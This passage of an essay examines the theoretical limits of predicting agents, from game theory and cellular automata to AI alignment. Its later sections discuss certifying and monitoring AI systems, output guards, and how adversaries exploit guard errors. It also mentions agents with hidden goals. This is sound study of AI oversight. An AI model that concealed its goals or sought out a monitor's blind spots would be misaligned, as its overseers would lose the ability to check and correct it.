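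The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If both were sure to play a particular side and both forecasts were nearly right, the player about to lose would switch. So at least one player must choose at random. But a strict maximiser chooses at random only if both options have exactly the same expected payoff.

Suppose B wins 1 when the coins differ and loses 1 when they match, except that B loses only 1 − w when both are tails. If B expects A to play heads with probability 0.49, heads and tails are equally good for B only if w is 4/51. After any number of rounds there are finitely many possible histories, and therefore finitely many possible forecasts, each of which makes B's two choices equally good at only one value of w. If w is drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that it equals any of these values is zero. B therefore almost never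 has a reason to choose at random, and the same goes for A. Foster and Young need a much longer proof for patient players, who can make their later moves depend on earlier ones.

The result depends on exact maximisation, so the argument would not apply to a player who chose at random whenever the two options were nearly equal. It also depends on the payoffs being hidden, since players who know them can predict each other's probabilities in the one-dollar game.

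Foster and Young stress that the difficulty is for the players. An observer may still find regularities in the players' average behaviour. In matching pennies, for example, if each player responds to how often the other has played heads so far, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium. A hidden predictor who also knew both players' payoffs and learning rules could often do better, by calculating the moves of players who don't choose at random.

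### Programs that prove things about each other

Two agents can also use predictions of each other to cooperate. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *open-source game theory*, the players are programs that can read each other's code. If each program predicted the other by simulating it, the first would simulate the second simulating the first, and so on forever.

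In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues analysed programs that search for proofs instead. Each looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Write a for "program A cooperates", b for "program B cooperates" and □s for "the axioms prove s". Two such programs cooperate for the following reasons:

1. By the programs' code, a is true exactly when □b is, and b is true exactly when □a is. The axioms can prove both facts.
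2. Let c be the statement that both programs cooperate. If the axioms prove c, they prove a and they prove b, so by step 1 both programs cooperate. The axioms can prove this too, so they prove □c → c.
3. Löb's theorem states that if the axioms prove □c → c, they also prove c. So the axioms prove that both programs cooperate.
4. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both do.

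Löb's theorem is surprising because □c → c seems to mean only that c is true if it has a proof. The theorem's proof uses a self-referring sentence L, which is equivalent to □L → c. If the axioms prove L, they prove □L → c. They also prove □L, because a proof of L can be verified from the axioms, and therefore they prove c. This argument can itself be carried out from the axioms, so they prove □L → □c. Together with the assumption □c → c, this gives □L → c, which is equivalent to L. The axioms therefore prove L, hence □L, and hence c.

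The rule "cooperate if the other cooperates" is by itself consistent with both programs cooperating or both defecting. When the programs search for proofs, both cooperate. This works even if they are written quite differently, as long as the axioms can prove that each follows the rule. Against a program that always defects, a program of this kind defects too, because there is no proof of cooperation to find (assuming that the axioms prove no falsehoods). An unlimited search might never end, but Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which gives the same cooperation if the limit is large enough.

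If the rule is reversed, the program uses proof search to avoid prediction. Program R searches for a proof, at most N symbols long, that R will flash green. It flashes red if it finds one and green otherwise. If R found such a proof, it would flash red, and a record of its run would prove that it does. The axioms would then prove both that R flashes green and that it flashes red. So if the axioms are consistent, R finds no such proof and flashes green. The record of R's whole search proves this, but it has more than N symbols. A predictor can therefore predict R correctly if it can use longer proofs than R does, as Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven would suggest.

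### Interaction and computation

Accounts differ on whether all these failures have the same cause. Takács reports in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Victor Gijsbers traces them to Turing's work on the halting problem. Like the program D in the halting problem argument, an agent that can run the predictor's algorithm can defeat the predictor, even if the predictor stands outside the universe. This explanation is right about Scriven's avoider, but it doesn't explain the box with two lights, which has only two possible inputs and poses no undecidable questions.

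Takács goes further and concludes that no deterministic system can ever be predicted, but the thermostat is deterministic and can be predicted. Part of the argument is that learning a prediction changes a person's brain, which makes the prediction out of date. But a changed brain can still make the same choice. Lloyd could have heard his wife predict that he would order the half plate of chile rellenos and still ordered it.

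Two changes help to separate interaction from computation, namely hiding the prediction from the agent and giving the predictor more time:

| Agent | Does hiding the prediction help? | Does more computing time help? |
|---|---|---|
| Box with two lights | Yes, completely | No |
| Avoider with a deadline | No, because it can calculate the prediction | Yes, if the prediction stays hidden |
| Waiting agents, as a family | No | No algorithm answers every case |

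The box is hard to predict only because of interaction, and the waiting agents only because of computation. The avoider is hard to predict for both reasons, since it reacts to the prediction but has to compute it first. Foster and Young's players face a different limit, which comes from interaction and missing information. Unlimited computing power would not help them, because they could still learn only from each other's past moves.

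## What can be predicted about an irreducible agent

If an agent is computationally irreducible, nobody can find its exact state at step one million much faster than by running it for about a million steps. But an observer often wants to know much less, such as whether the agent will succeed or roughly where it will end up. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues that irreducibility rules out prediction only at the highest standards, which demand an answer for every case, over unlimited time or with perfect precision.

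### Exact and approximate answers

One of several readings of Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is based on the halting problem. It rules out only a single algorithm that works for every computation, so different algorithms could still handle different computations.

Under Zwirn's definition, an irreducible process can be sped up by at most a constant factor, and Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that constant factors matter in any finite run. Suppose two programs calculate the size of a bacterial population that doubles every generation. One adds the new bacteria one at a time, which takes $2^n - 1$ additions for n generations. The other doubles the total n times but wastes 100 steps on each doubling. The second program is much faster for large n, but the first is faster for the first nine generations. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds that the difference between two programs whose running times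 grow at the same rate becomes insignificant as n increases. This is mistaken, because a program that is 100 times faster stays 100 times faster however large n is. Correcting the mistake strengthens the objection, since a forecast that takes one day instead of 100 is useful.

Other writers call a process irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Finding the shortest route through many towns is one NP-hard problem. But only finding the exact answer is hard in this sense, and fast methods often find a route nearly as short. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an experiment in which an amoeba found approximate solutions in linear time.

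This reply is weaker for yes-or-no questions. A route 5% longer than the shortest may be good enough, but no answer is nearly correct when the question is whether a lamp will be on at step t. Here a predictor can lower its standards only by being wrong about some agents or by giving probabilities. Forecasters grade such predictions with the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}(p_{ij}-E_{ij})^2$$

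where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome j on occasion i, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. With two possible outcomes, the best score is 0 and the worst is 2. Tabatabaei Ghomi compares two forecasters who each name the right weather on six days out of ten. One is always 60% confident and scores 0.48, while the other is always 90% confident and scores 0.66. Someone who said "50%" every day would score 0.5, so the overconfident forecasts are worse than no forecast at all.

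### The dispute about emergence

Tabatabaei Ghomi criticises a theory of emergence. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if nobody can derive it except by simulating the parts. The position of the ball in a pinball machine is supposed to be an example, whereas a formula gives the position of an ideal pendulum at any time. Huneman's *Emergence Made Ontological?* (2008) similarly defines emergence as the incompressibility of a simulation. This makes emergence a fact about the process, regardless of what an observer knows. Huneman also expects the interesting cases to show stable regularities on a larger scale, where the irreducibility disappears.

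Tabatabaei Ghomi replies with a dilemma. If "unpredictable" means impossible to predict with perfect accuracy, every natural system is unpredictable, including a real pendulum, and the definition doesn't distinguish any system from the rest. If the standard is lower, irreducibility no longer guarantees unpredictability, and someone has to choose how accurate a prediction must be.

The first half of the dilemma holds for physical systems, which nobody can measure perfectly, but not for formal ones. Rule 90 and Rule 30 are both exactly specified, yet a formula gives the colour of any cell under Rule 90 and nobody has found one for Rule 30. Requiring perfect accuracy therefore does distinguish between formal processes, and Huneman can still call the distinction objective. The second half is harder to answer, because we can't tell from the irreducibility of the details how well a rougher prediction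 might do. Someone who wants to predict an agent needs to know whether a rougher description of the agent follows a rule of its own.

### Summaries of cellular automata

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such descriptions of the 256 simplest cellular automata. Their procedure is a form of *coarse-graining*, which replaces detailed states with fewer summary states:

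1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a projection P, which replaces each block with a single summary cell and loses some information.
3. Look for a new rule B that predicts the summary. Summarising the row and running B for one step must give the same result as running the original rule A for N steps and then summarising.

Nothing travels more than N cells in N steps, so it is enough to check every combination of three neighbouring blocks:

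$$P\big(A^N(x_1,x_2,x_3)\big) = B\big(P(x_1),P(x_2),P(x_3)\big)$$

Here $A^N$ gives the contents of the middle block after N steps. The attempt fails if two combinations have the same summaries now but different summaries N steps later.

Under Rule 146, for example, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if one neighbour is the only black cell of the three. The pattern looks random, but it can be summarised by grouping the cells into blocks of three and counting a block as black only if all three cells are black. Three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in a row, so a block is black after three steps only if it and the blocks on either side were black before. The summary therefore follows Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. This gives an obvious shortcut, because after 3t steps a block is black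 if and only if it and the t blocks on each side of it were black at the start.

The summary is exact, but it leaves out nearly everything. The probability that a block is black is 1 in 8 in a random starting row, 1 in 512 after three steps, and 1 in 32,768 after six. The summary soon turns almost completely white, and an observer can't use it to learn about the irregular pattern of shorter black stretches that the row keeps producing.

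Israeli and Goldenfeld found a summary for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, with their mirror images and the versions that swap black and white. Their search for two-colour summaries covered every projection of blocks of up to four cells. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended it to blocks of seven cells. Trying every projection of blocks that size would have taken about $10^{27}$ years, but their program abandons a partial projection as soon as it breaks the equation above. It found 56 new pairs of rules in which one summarises the other, all with blocks of five or six cells. The same 16 rules still had no summary, and nobody knows how to prove that a rule has none at any block size.

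### A universal rule with a predictable summary

Rule 110 is among the 240, although it is universal. One of its summaries uses blocks of five cells and marks a block only if its cells are white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces this pattern, so it can appear only in the starting row. After that row the summary is blank, and it follows Rule 0, which turns every cell white.

In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld accept that this example may seem trivial. Song and Grochow explain that finding a summary that follows Rule 0 just means finding a block the automaton never produces. But the example settles a reachability question for every starting row of a universal system. If that five-cell pattern were the only dangerous one, an observer wouldn't need to know anything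 else about the row's future.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a 14-colour universal automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. The design leaves some entries of the rule table open. If those entries are set to leave a cell's colour unchanged, each pair of cells can be summarised by one of four colours, and this summary never changes. It records three kinds of persistent structure, so an observer can read their positions for all time from the starting row, but the computation around them remains as hard to predict as before.

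*Software in the natural world* (2024) points out that conserved quantities are a familiar case of a summary that never changes. For example, Rule 184 is a simple traffic model in which each black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is free. On a circular road, the number of cars stays the same.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also suggest that almost every automaton has a summary if the blocks are large enough. They tested 10,000 random rules for each setting, with different numbers of colours, and the share with a block that can never reappear approached 100% as the blocks grew. This supports the claim, but only for summaries of the Rule 0 kind. A second experiment, which required P to divide the colours equally between the two summary values, excluded most of the trivial cases and also supported the claim. Neither experiment shows that the summary will include what an observer wants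 to know.

That may be a greater problem for agents than for automata. Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues argue in *More complex complexity* that prediction by coarse-graining loses more information in biology than in physics, and the most in human societies. The temperature and pressure of a gas obey a simple law because the gas has many molecules and they follow fixed rules. Organisms differ from one another, and evolution changes what they can do. A summary that works for a forest this century may omit the trait that matters in the next. The argument is plausible, but Beckage and colleagues do not measure the loss in any of these systems.

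### Regulation moves the uncertainty

Pursuing a goal can make an agent's behaviour predictable in outline, because an observer who knows that a regulator works also knows roughly what value the regulated variable will have.

Ashby's *law of requisite variety* limits how far a regulator can reduce the number of possible outcomes. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. Then each outcome can result from at most R disturbances, one for each response, so there must be at least D/R outcomes. With 12 disturbances and four responses, even a perfect regulator leaves at least three outcomes. An observer who knows nothing about the disturbance can therefore, at best, narrow the outcome down from 12 possibilities to three.

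The law also implies that a regulator's success makes the outcome easier to predict, but not the regulator's actions. To reduce the outcomes to one, the regulator needs as many responses as there are disturbances, and it has to vary its response with the disturbance. In the third section's example, a heater kept a room within two degrees of its target although a Rule 110 automaton controlled the stove. The heater's output responds to every change in temperature, so it is as hard to predict as the stove: anyone who could predict the output exactly could also work out each time the stove fires.

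The prediction also depends on whether the regulator can counteract the disturbance. A real heater has a maximum output and cannot cool a room. If the stove added ten degrees at a time, the observer's two-degree range would be wrong, even if the heater followed its rule exactly.

### Predicting from goals

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict a system. In the *physical stance*, the observer uses the laws of physics and the system's exact state. In the *design stance*, the observer assumes that the system will work as its designer intended, which is how people know that an alarm clock will ring at the set time. In the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe given its situation and what it should want given its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

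An observer doesn't need to simulate a chess engine to expect it to defend its king. The engine may examine millions of positions before it moves, but the observer can skip that search by solving the engine's problem directly.

This works only if solving the problem is easier for the observer than running the agent. In a difficult position, finding the best move takes at least as much search as the engine performs. The method also assumes that the engine can find the best move and that there is only one. If three moves are equally good, the goal does not determine which one the engine will make.

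An observer can sometimes predict the result of an agent's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about characters much cleverer than himself. Suppose a weak chess player watches a friend play a grandmaster. The weak player can't always foresee the grandmaster's moves, because if he could, he would play equally well himself. But he can be nearly certain that the grandmaster will win.

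Chess ratings quantify this certainty. Under the usual formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to score 99%. The ratings depend only on past results, so the prediction doesn't require understanding how the stronger player thinks.

Vingean uncertainty is different from irreducibility. It arises when the predictor is less capable than the agent, and it would disappear if the predictor had the agent's program and enough time to run it. Irreducibility limits even a predictor who has the program, because running it is too slow to serve as a shortcut. The two often occur together, and in both cases the predictor can still be confident about the outcome.

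These predictions depend on identifying the agent's goal correctly. A teacher who is secretly letting a pupil win may play most of a game just like a teacher who is trying to win. An observer who assumes the teacher is trying to win will predict most of the moves correctly but get the result wrong. Watching more games may not help, because the two goals may lead to different moves only in a few critical positions. Confidence in the agent's ability makes the error worse, since a capable agent with an unexpected goal is likely to achieve it.

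### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Predicting an agent with the intentional stance requires knowing its beliefs as well as its goals. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem is not enough to reveal those beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem's "model" can be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

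A stronger result holds for agents that can pursue many goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see all of it. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, $P_{ss'}(a)$. There are at least two actions, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. Given a goal, the agent chooses its actions deterministically. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

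The observer recovers the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Imagine a robot and a sticking door that opens on 70% of pushes. The robot will push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt. It can succeed in either of two ways, by having the door open at most r times or by having it open more than r times, but it has to commit itself to one of them by its first action. The chances are:

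| r | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most r openings | 15% | 35% | 62% | 85% |
| More than r openings | 85% | 65% | 38% | 15% |

The best robot chooses "more than r" up to r = 6 and "at most r" from r = 7. An observer who sees this switch can conclude that the door opens on between 64% and 75% of pushes. With 1,000 pushes instead of ten, the switch would determine the percentage to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The observer can read the robot's first action for each r from its policy, so nobody has to push the door.

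An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong place. At r = 7, for example, choosing "more than r" gives a 38% chance of success instead of 62%, which the definition permits if δ is 0.4. The recovered probability $\hat P$ is therefore less precise, but Richens and colleagues prove that its error is limited:

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

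If the true probability is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.007 for n = 10,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it meets the requirement for long enough goals. Nothing can be recovered from an agent that is only good at goals for the next step, because it needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely.

The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to the given length, although the proof uses only n of them. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet this assumption, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet a simplified version of the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

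### What the recovered model can predict

The recovered model describes the environment, so it cannot by itself predict the agent. The outside predictor in Azadi's argument already has a full description of the environment and would gain nothing from the model. The model is more useful to a real observer who understands the environment less well than the agent does. If that observer knows the agent's goal, they can use the model to work out which plans are likely to succeed, and expect the agent to do nearly as well as the best of them. The model does not show which goal the agent will pursue outside the test. The method also works only on an agent that accepts any goal the observer sets, which excludes the heater and probably the bacterium.

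Richens and colleagues describe a variant that comes closer to recovering beliefs. It assumes the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong. The same procedure then recovers that model, with the same limit on the error. An observer who knew that a robot overestimated its chances with the door could predict that it would waste time pushing. But this variant assumes from the start that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently.

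Small errors in a model can add up over a long plan. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) uses a bound on the resulting error. For a goal with n sub-goals, a policy's chance of success in the model differs from its chance in the real environment by at most nΔ, where Δ measures how far apart the model and the environment are. If Δ is 0.01, a forecast for ten sub-goals could be off by up to ten percentage points. For 100 sub-goals, the bound is 100 percentage points, so it no longer limits the error.

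Rare events are a more serious problem. If an action has one chance in a thousand of causing an accident, and δ is 0.1, the error bound for n = 101 is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. The agent can therefore satisfy the definition without having learned that the accident is possible. Richens and colleagues note that such gaps can exist for any finite n, or whenever δ is above zero. A predictor that relies on the recovered model would then miss the possibility of an accident too.

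Averages can hide rare failures. In the experiments, one measure of ability was the longest goal at which an agent's average shortfall from the best possible performance stayed within 4%. Over 1,000 goals, an agent could meet that threshold by performing perfectly on 960 and failing completely on the other 40, and a model of the environment would not show which 40.

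## Certifying an agent from its code and monitoring its actions

A model recovered from an agent's choices can miss the rare situations in which the agent fails. Certifying the agent would cover those situations too, because it means proving from the code that the agent will never do certain things, whatever input it receives.

### Rice's theorem applied to alignment

An AI system is *aligned* if it does what people intend. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that someone has already expressed these intentions as a *judge*, a program that takes an input and the resulting output, then approves or rejects the output. The judge rejects at least one output, and for every input it approves at least one. A *verifier* would decide from any model's code whether the judge would approve the model's output on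 every input.

Two arguments show that no verifier can correctly judge the alignment of every model. The first reuses the halting problem argument, with a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then acts so that the verdict is wrong. The second uses Rice's theorem. Alignment depends only on a model's outputs, and some models are aligned while others are not, so no algorithm can decide for every model whether it is aligned.

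The definition leaves it unclear whether a model that never answers is aligned. It could count as aligned because it never gives a rejected output, or as misaligned because it never gives an approved one, but Rice's theorem applies under either reading.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. But undecidability is a property of a family of questions and does not imply irreducibility, as the example of the idling machine showed. A particular model can still be easy to certify, for example if it gives the same approved output to every input.

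Melo and colleagues expect the objection that real computers have finite memory. They answer that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one, which would in turn need a still larger one to check it. This overstates the memory required, because the counter method from the fifth section needs only about twice the memory of the system it checks. The time it takes, though, can double with every extra bit of memory in that system.

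### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues leave open the possibility of aligned AI. They propose building models from parts and operations that already have proofs, instead of verifying arbitrary models after the fact. A finite set of these yields an endless but incomplete list of proven systems. Amer and colleagues show that any procedure that lists only programs that never take a harmful action must omit infinitely many such programs.

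The operations have to preserve the property, and this needs its own proof. The proof is easy for halting, because if two programs always halt, running one after the other always halts too. Other properties may not be preserved. Suppose a judge approves any crane program that raises the load by at most one metre. Two approved programs, run one after the other, can raise it by two metres.

A neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts, because each layer performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has L bits, a verifier can run the judge on all $2^L$ inputs, but this is practical only for tiny inputs. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are about $10^{236}$ possible inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest checking regions of inputs on which the network is linear instead of individual inputs.

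Their simplest proposal doesn't require verifying the network. The system runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge approves. For example, if a network should output a probability, the system can replace anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. The whole system is then aligned by construction, although the default may be useless and writing the judge is the hard part.

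### Is halting enough?

Melo and colleagues want every model to halt because the judge can assess an output only after the model produces it. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, they point out that a language model with an output limit always halts, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may not. They propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable.

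If inputs can have any length, no algorithm can decide, for every model that always halts, whether the model always answers "good". For any program p, we can build a model that receives a number n, runs p for n steps, and answers "bad" if p has stopped by then and "good" otherwise. This model halts on every input, and it answers "bad" to some input if and only if p halts. An algorithm that could check every such model would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

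A counter with a fixed limit solves this problem, because an agent can read only a limited amount of input in a limited number of steps. The limit has to be small for the check to be practical. Melo and colleagues give $2^{80}$ steps as an example of a tractable time, but at a billion steps per second, that many steps would take about 38 million years.

Halting is not necessary either. The heater from the third section runs forever, yet a shrinking bound proves that it never overshoots by two degrees. A judge can check each output of an endless loop, as long as each output arrives in finite time. Melo and colleagues accept that decidability is only a starting point, since a system whose alignment is decidable may be misaligned.

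### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita replies that a restriction to finite, halting machines only moves the difficulty elsewhere. The reply uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 about *first-order sentences*, which describe objects and their relations with phrases such as "for every object" and "there is an object". Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with definite relations between them.

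The proof turns any program p into a sentence that describes a grid with one row for each step of a run. The first row is p's starting state, each later row follows from the one before by p's rules, and some row shows that p has halted. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if p halts. An algorithm for Trakhtenbrot's problem could test whether the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures, which would solve the halting problem.

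Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware, but concedes that an exhaustive search can determine whether any fixed finite structure is safe. The second point matters more to an engineer, who has to certify a particular crane controller with a known amount of memory. Even a claim about infinitely many sizes can have a short proof for a particular design. For example, the fourth section's lamp controller has three positions, but a version with N positions cycles through all 2N of its joint states for every N.

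Searching a fixed structure may take too long, since the general problem for finite systems is PSPACE-hard. If P and PSPACE differ, no polynomial-time method can solve the worst cases. Gumbau Mezquita states that no sub-exponential method can either, but that does not follow from the assumption.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

The reply is stronger for an agent that modifies its own code, because a certificate for one version may not apply to the next. Let Φ be the rule by which programs rewrite themselves, so that program x becomes Φ(x). Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an algorithm can tell if x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe.

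The theorem makes three assumptions about Φ and safety:

- The successor's behaviour depends only on the original program's behaviour.
- A program that never answers is unsafe, and so is its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Keeping its status is then a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program.

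The three assumptions do not imply Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor. Suppose Φ replaces every program with one that never answers. All three assumptions hold, and no algorithm can decide which programs keep their status, because these are exactly the unsafe ones. But the successor of a safe program is always unsafe, so the prediction is trivial for any program known to be safe.

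The inference does hold for some other rules. For example, a program might count as safe if it answers "yes" to question 1, and its successor might answer each question as the original answers the next one. A safe program would then have a safe successor if and only if it answers "yes" to question 2. The program could run any computation before answering question 2, so no algorithm can always tell whether its successor is safe.

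### Accepting only proven changes

A designer can forbid such a rule and require the agent to submit each change with a proof that the new version has the required property. A separate program then rejects the change unless the proof is correct. Checking a proof is mechanical, because it only requires verifying each step. If the first version has the property and the checker works, every later version has it too.

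A chess engine could use this method to rewrite its search forever, with a proof for each version that it plays only legal moves. Its choice of moves can keep changing, so it is a counterexample to Gumbau Mezquita's claim that lasting certification is available only to systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. In discussing practical methods, Gumbau Mezquita concedes in the same paper that the theorem doesn't apply when the permitted changes are restricted, and that attached proofs keep verification fast. However, the agent must wait for the check and give up safe changes whose proofs are too long or don't exist.

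The proof must also cover the effect of the change itself. For example, the heater from the third section settles at its target with either $k_p = 0.1$ and $k_i = 0.09$ or $k_p = 1.5$ and $k_i = 1.4$. But if it repeatedly spends five steps on the first setting and one on the second, its deviations grow by a factor of about 4.4 each round. Separate proofs that each setting is stable would not reveal this. The legality of chess moves is a simpler property because it concerns one move at a time.

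In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an agent that rewrites its own code only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It can rewrite any part of the code, including its method of searching for proofs. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes a difficulty for agents that create successors, the *Löbian obstacle*. To conclude that its successor will act only on true statements because it acts only on statements the successor has proved, the agent would have to prove "if c has a proof, c is true" for every statement c on which the successor might act. By Löb's theorem, the agent's axioms prove this only for statements that they already prove.

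A fixed checker that the agent cannot alter avoids this problem, because the agent never has to justify trusting a new checker. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own tools and methods for proving theorems. A program outside their control checks the results with Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and this check is the only test of whether an agent has solved a problem.

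*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies proofs to the software that surrounds a language model. Agents can write new tools for themselves, but every tool is limited to the permissions the agent already holds. Two of the proven properties are that no agent can grant itself permissions and that a new agent never starts with more permissions than its parent. If a change to the system's code breaks a proven property, the code no longer compiles.

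These proofs limit what an agent can do, whatever it tries to do. Eisenach and colleagues list what the proofs do not cover. For example, they prove that an agent cannot name a file path that leads outside its own folders, but this proof covers only the text of the path. A file inside those folders may be a link to one outside, so the system has to check for links while it runs.

### Who checks the checker?

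Gumbau Mezquita also considers having one AI supervise another, and argues that a supervisor must itself be universal to audit a universal system fully. If the supervisor also modifies itself, no algorithm can certify that it will keep supervising correctly. A second supervisor above it has the same problem, so the system at the top is always uncertified. A weaker supervisor would observe only finitely many of the agent's responses, and the agent could fail on other inputs.

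This leaves out supervisors that read code. A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs, and a program can check the proof without running the agent or matching its abilities. The proof checker also does not need to modify itself, although the theorem assumes that every supervisor does. People still have to trust the checker, the axioms, the hardware and the statement that the proof establishes. The regress therefore ends in assumptions, but these can concern a program small enough for experts to inspect.

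### Guards that judge outputs

One can inspect each of a model's outputs before anyone uses it, instead of proving that the model never produces a forbidden one. Amer and colleagues describe a language model as a *generator*, which turns a prompt and a series of random choices into an output. A *policy* is any set of forbidden outputs. A *guard* is an algorithm that receives the prompt and the output and always decides whether to block or pass the output. A guard is *exact* if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

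If the generator can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. Conversely, given an exact guard, we can decide whether any string is forbidden. We try prompts and random choices until the generator produces the string, which must happen eventually, and then check the guard's output.

For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, like any predictor for an undecidable problem. In particular, a guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. A guard that tosses coins must be wrong at least half the time on some output. It makes no difference if the guard is itself a language model. For a generator that can produce every string, the results include:

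| Forbidden outputs | Does an exact guard exist? |
|---|---|
| Text that contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic with addition only | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic with addition and multiplication | No |
| Programs that perform a harmful action within 1,000 steps on a given input | Yes |
| Programs that ever perform a harmful action on a given input | No |

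A rule forbidding messages that lead the reader to do harm is also undecidable if the reader can carry out any program exactly, however long it runs. Amer and colleagues stress that this reader is an idealisation and that the result is not a theorem about persuading people.

If a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can decide from a guard's code whether it blocks them all. For any program e, consider a guard that passes an output of length n if e halts within n steps and blocks it otherwise. If e never halts, the guard blocks everything. If e halts, the guard passes every sufficiently long output, including forbidden ones, so an algorithm that could certify guards would also solve the halting problem.

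### Bounded outputs and average error

Real language models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many outputs. An exact guard therefore exists for any policy, because a finite table can list the verdict for each output. But if the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can construct the correct guard for every length limit given only the limit. If one could, we could decide whether any string is forbidden by constructing the guard for its length and checking the string against it. This does not show that the guard for a particular limit is unavailable or would require a lot of computation.

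An exact guard may still be too slow to use. Großmann (2026) reports in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. According to Amer and colleagues, such results depend on cryptographic assumptions.

As the fifth section noted, a guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still have a low average error. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set contains, say, 99.9% of the probability. A guard can store the correct verdicts for that set and block everything else. It never passes a forbidden output, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a guard exists for every policy, but if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can construct the guard for every finite set.

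A low average error gives little protection against people who search for the guard's mistakes. Amer and colleagues write α for the probability that a use comes from an adversary, σ for the probability that the adversary then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ for the minimum loss this causes. The expected loss per use is at least ασλ. Even if the guard almost never fails in ordinary use, the expected loss is at least $50 per use if one use in 10,000 comes from an adversary who succeeds half the time and each success costs at least a million dollars.

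### Monitors that stop actions

A *monitor* watches a program while it runs and can stop it before its next action. A monitor's policy is a set of forbidden *traces*, which are finite sequences of actions. Any longer trace that begins with a forbidden one is also forbidden. An exact monitor stops a program just before its trace becomes forbidden and never interferes otherwise. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden traces is decidable.

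A monitor can easily enforce a policy that forbids a specified action. No general method can decide from a crane program's code whether the program will ever release the load in mid-air. But a monitor with access to the commands and the crane's position can refuse any "release" command given while the load is in the air. Undecidability and irreducibility make no difference here because the monitor doesn't need to predict anything.

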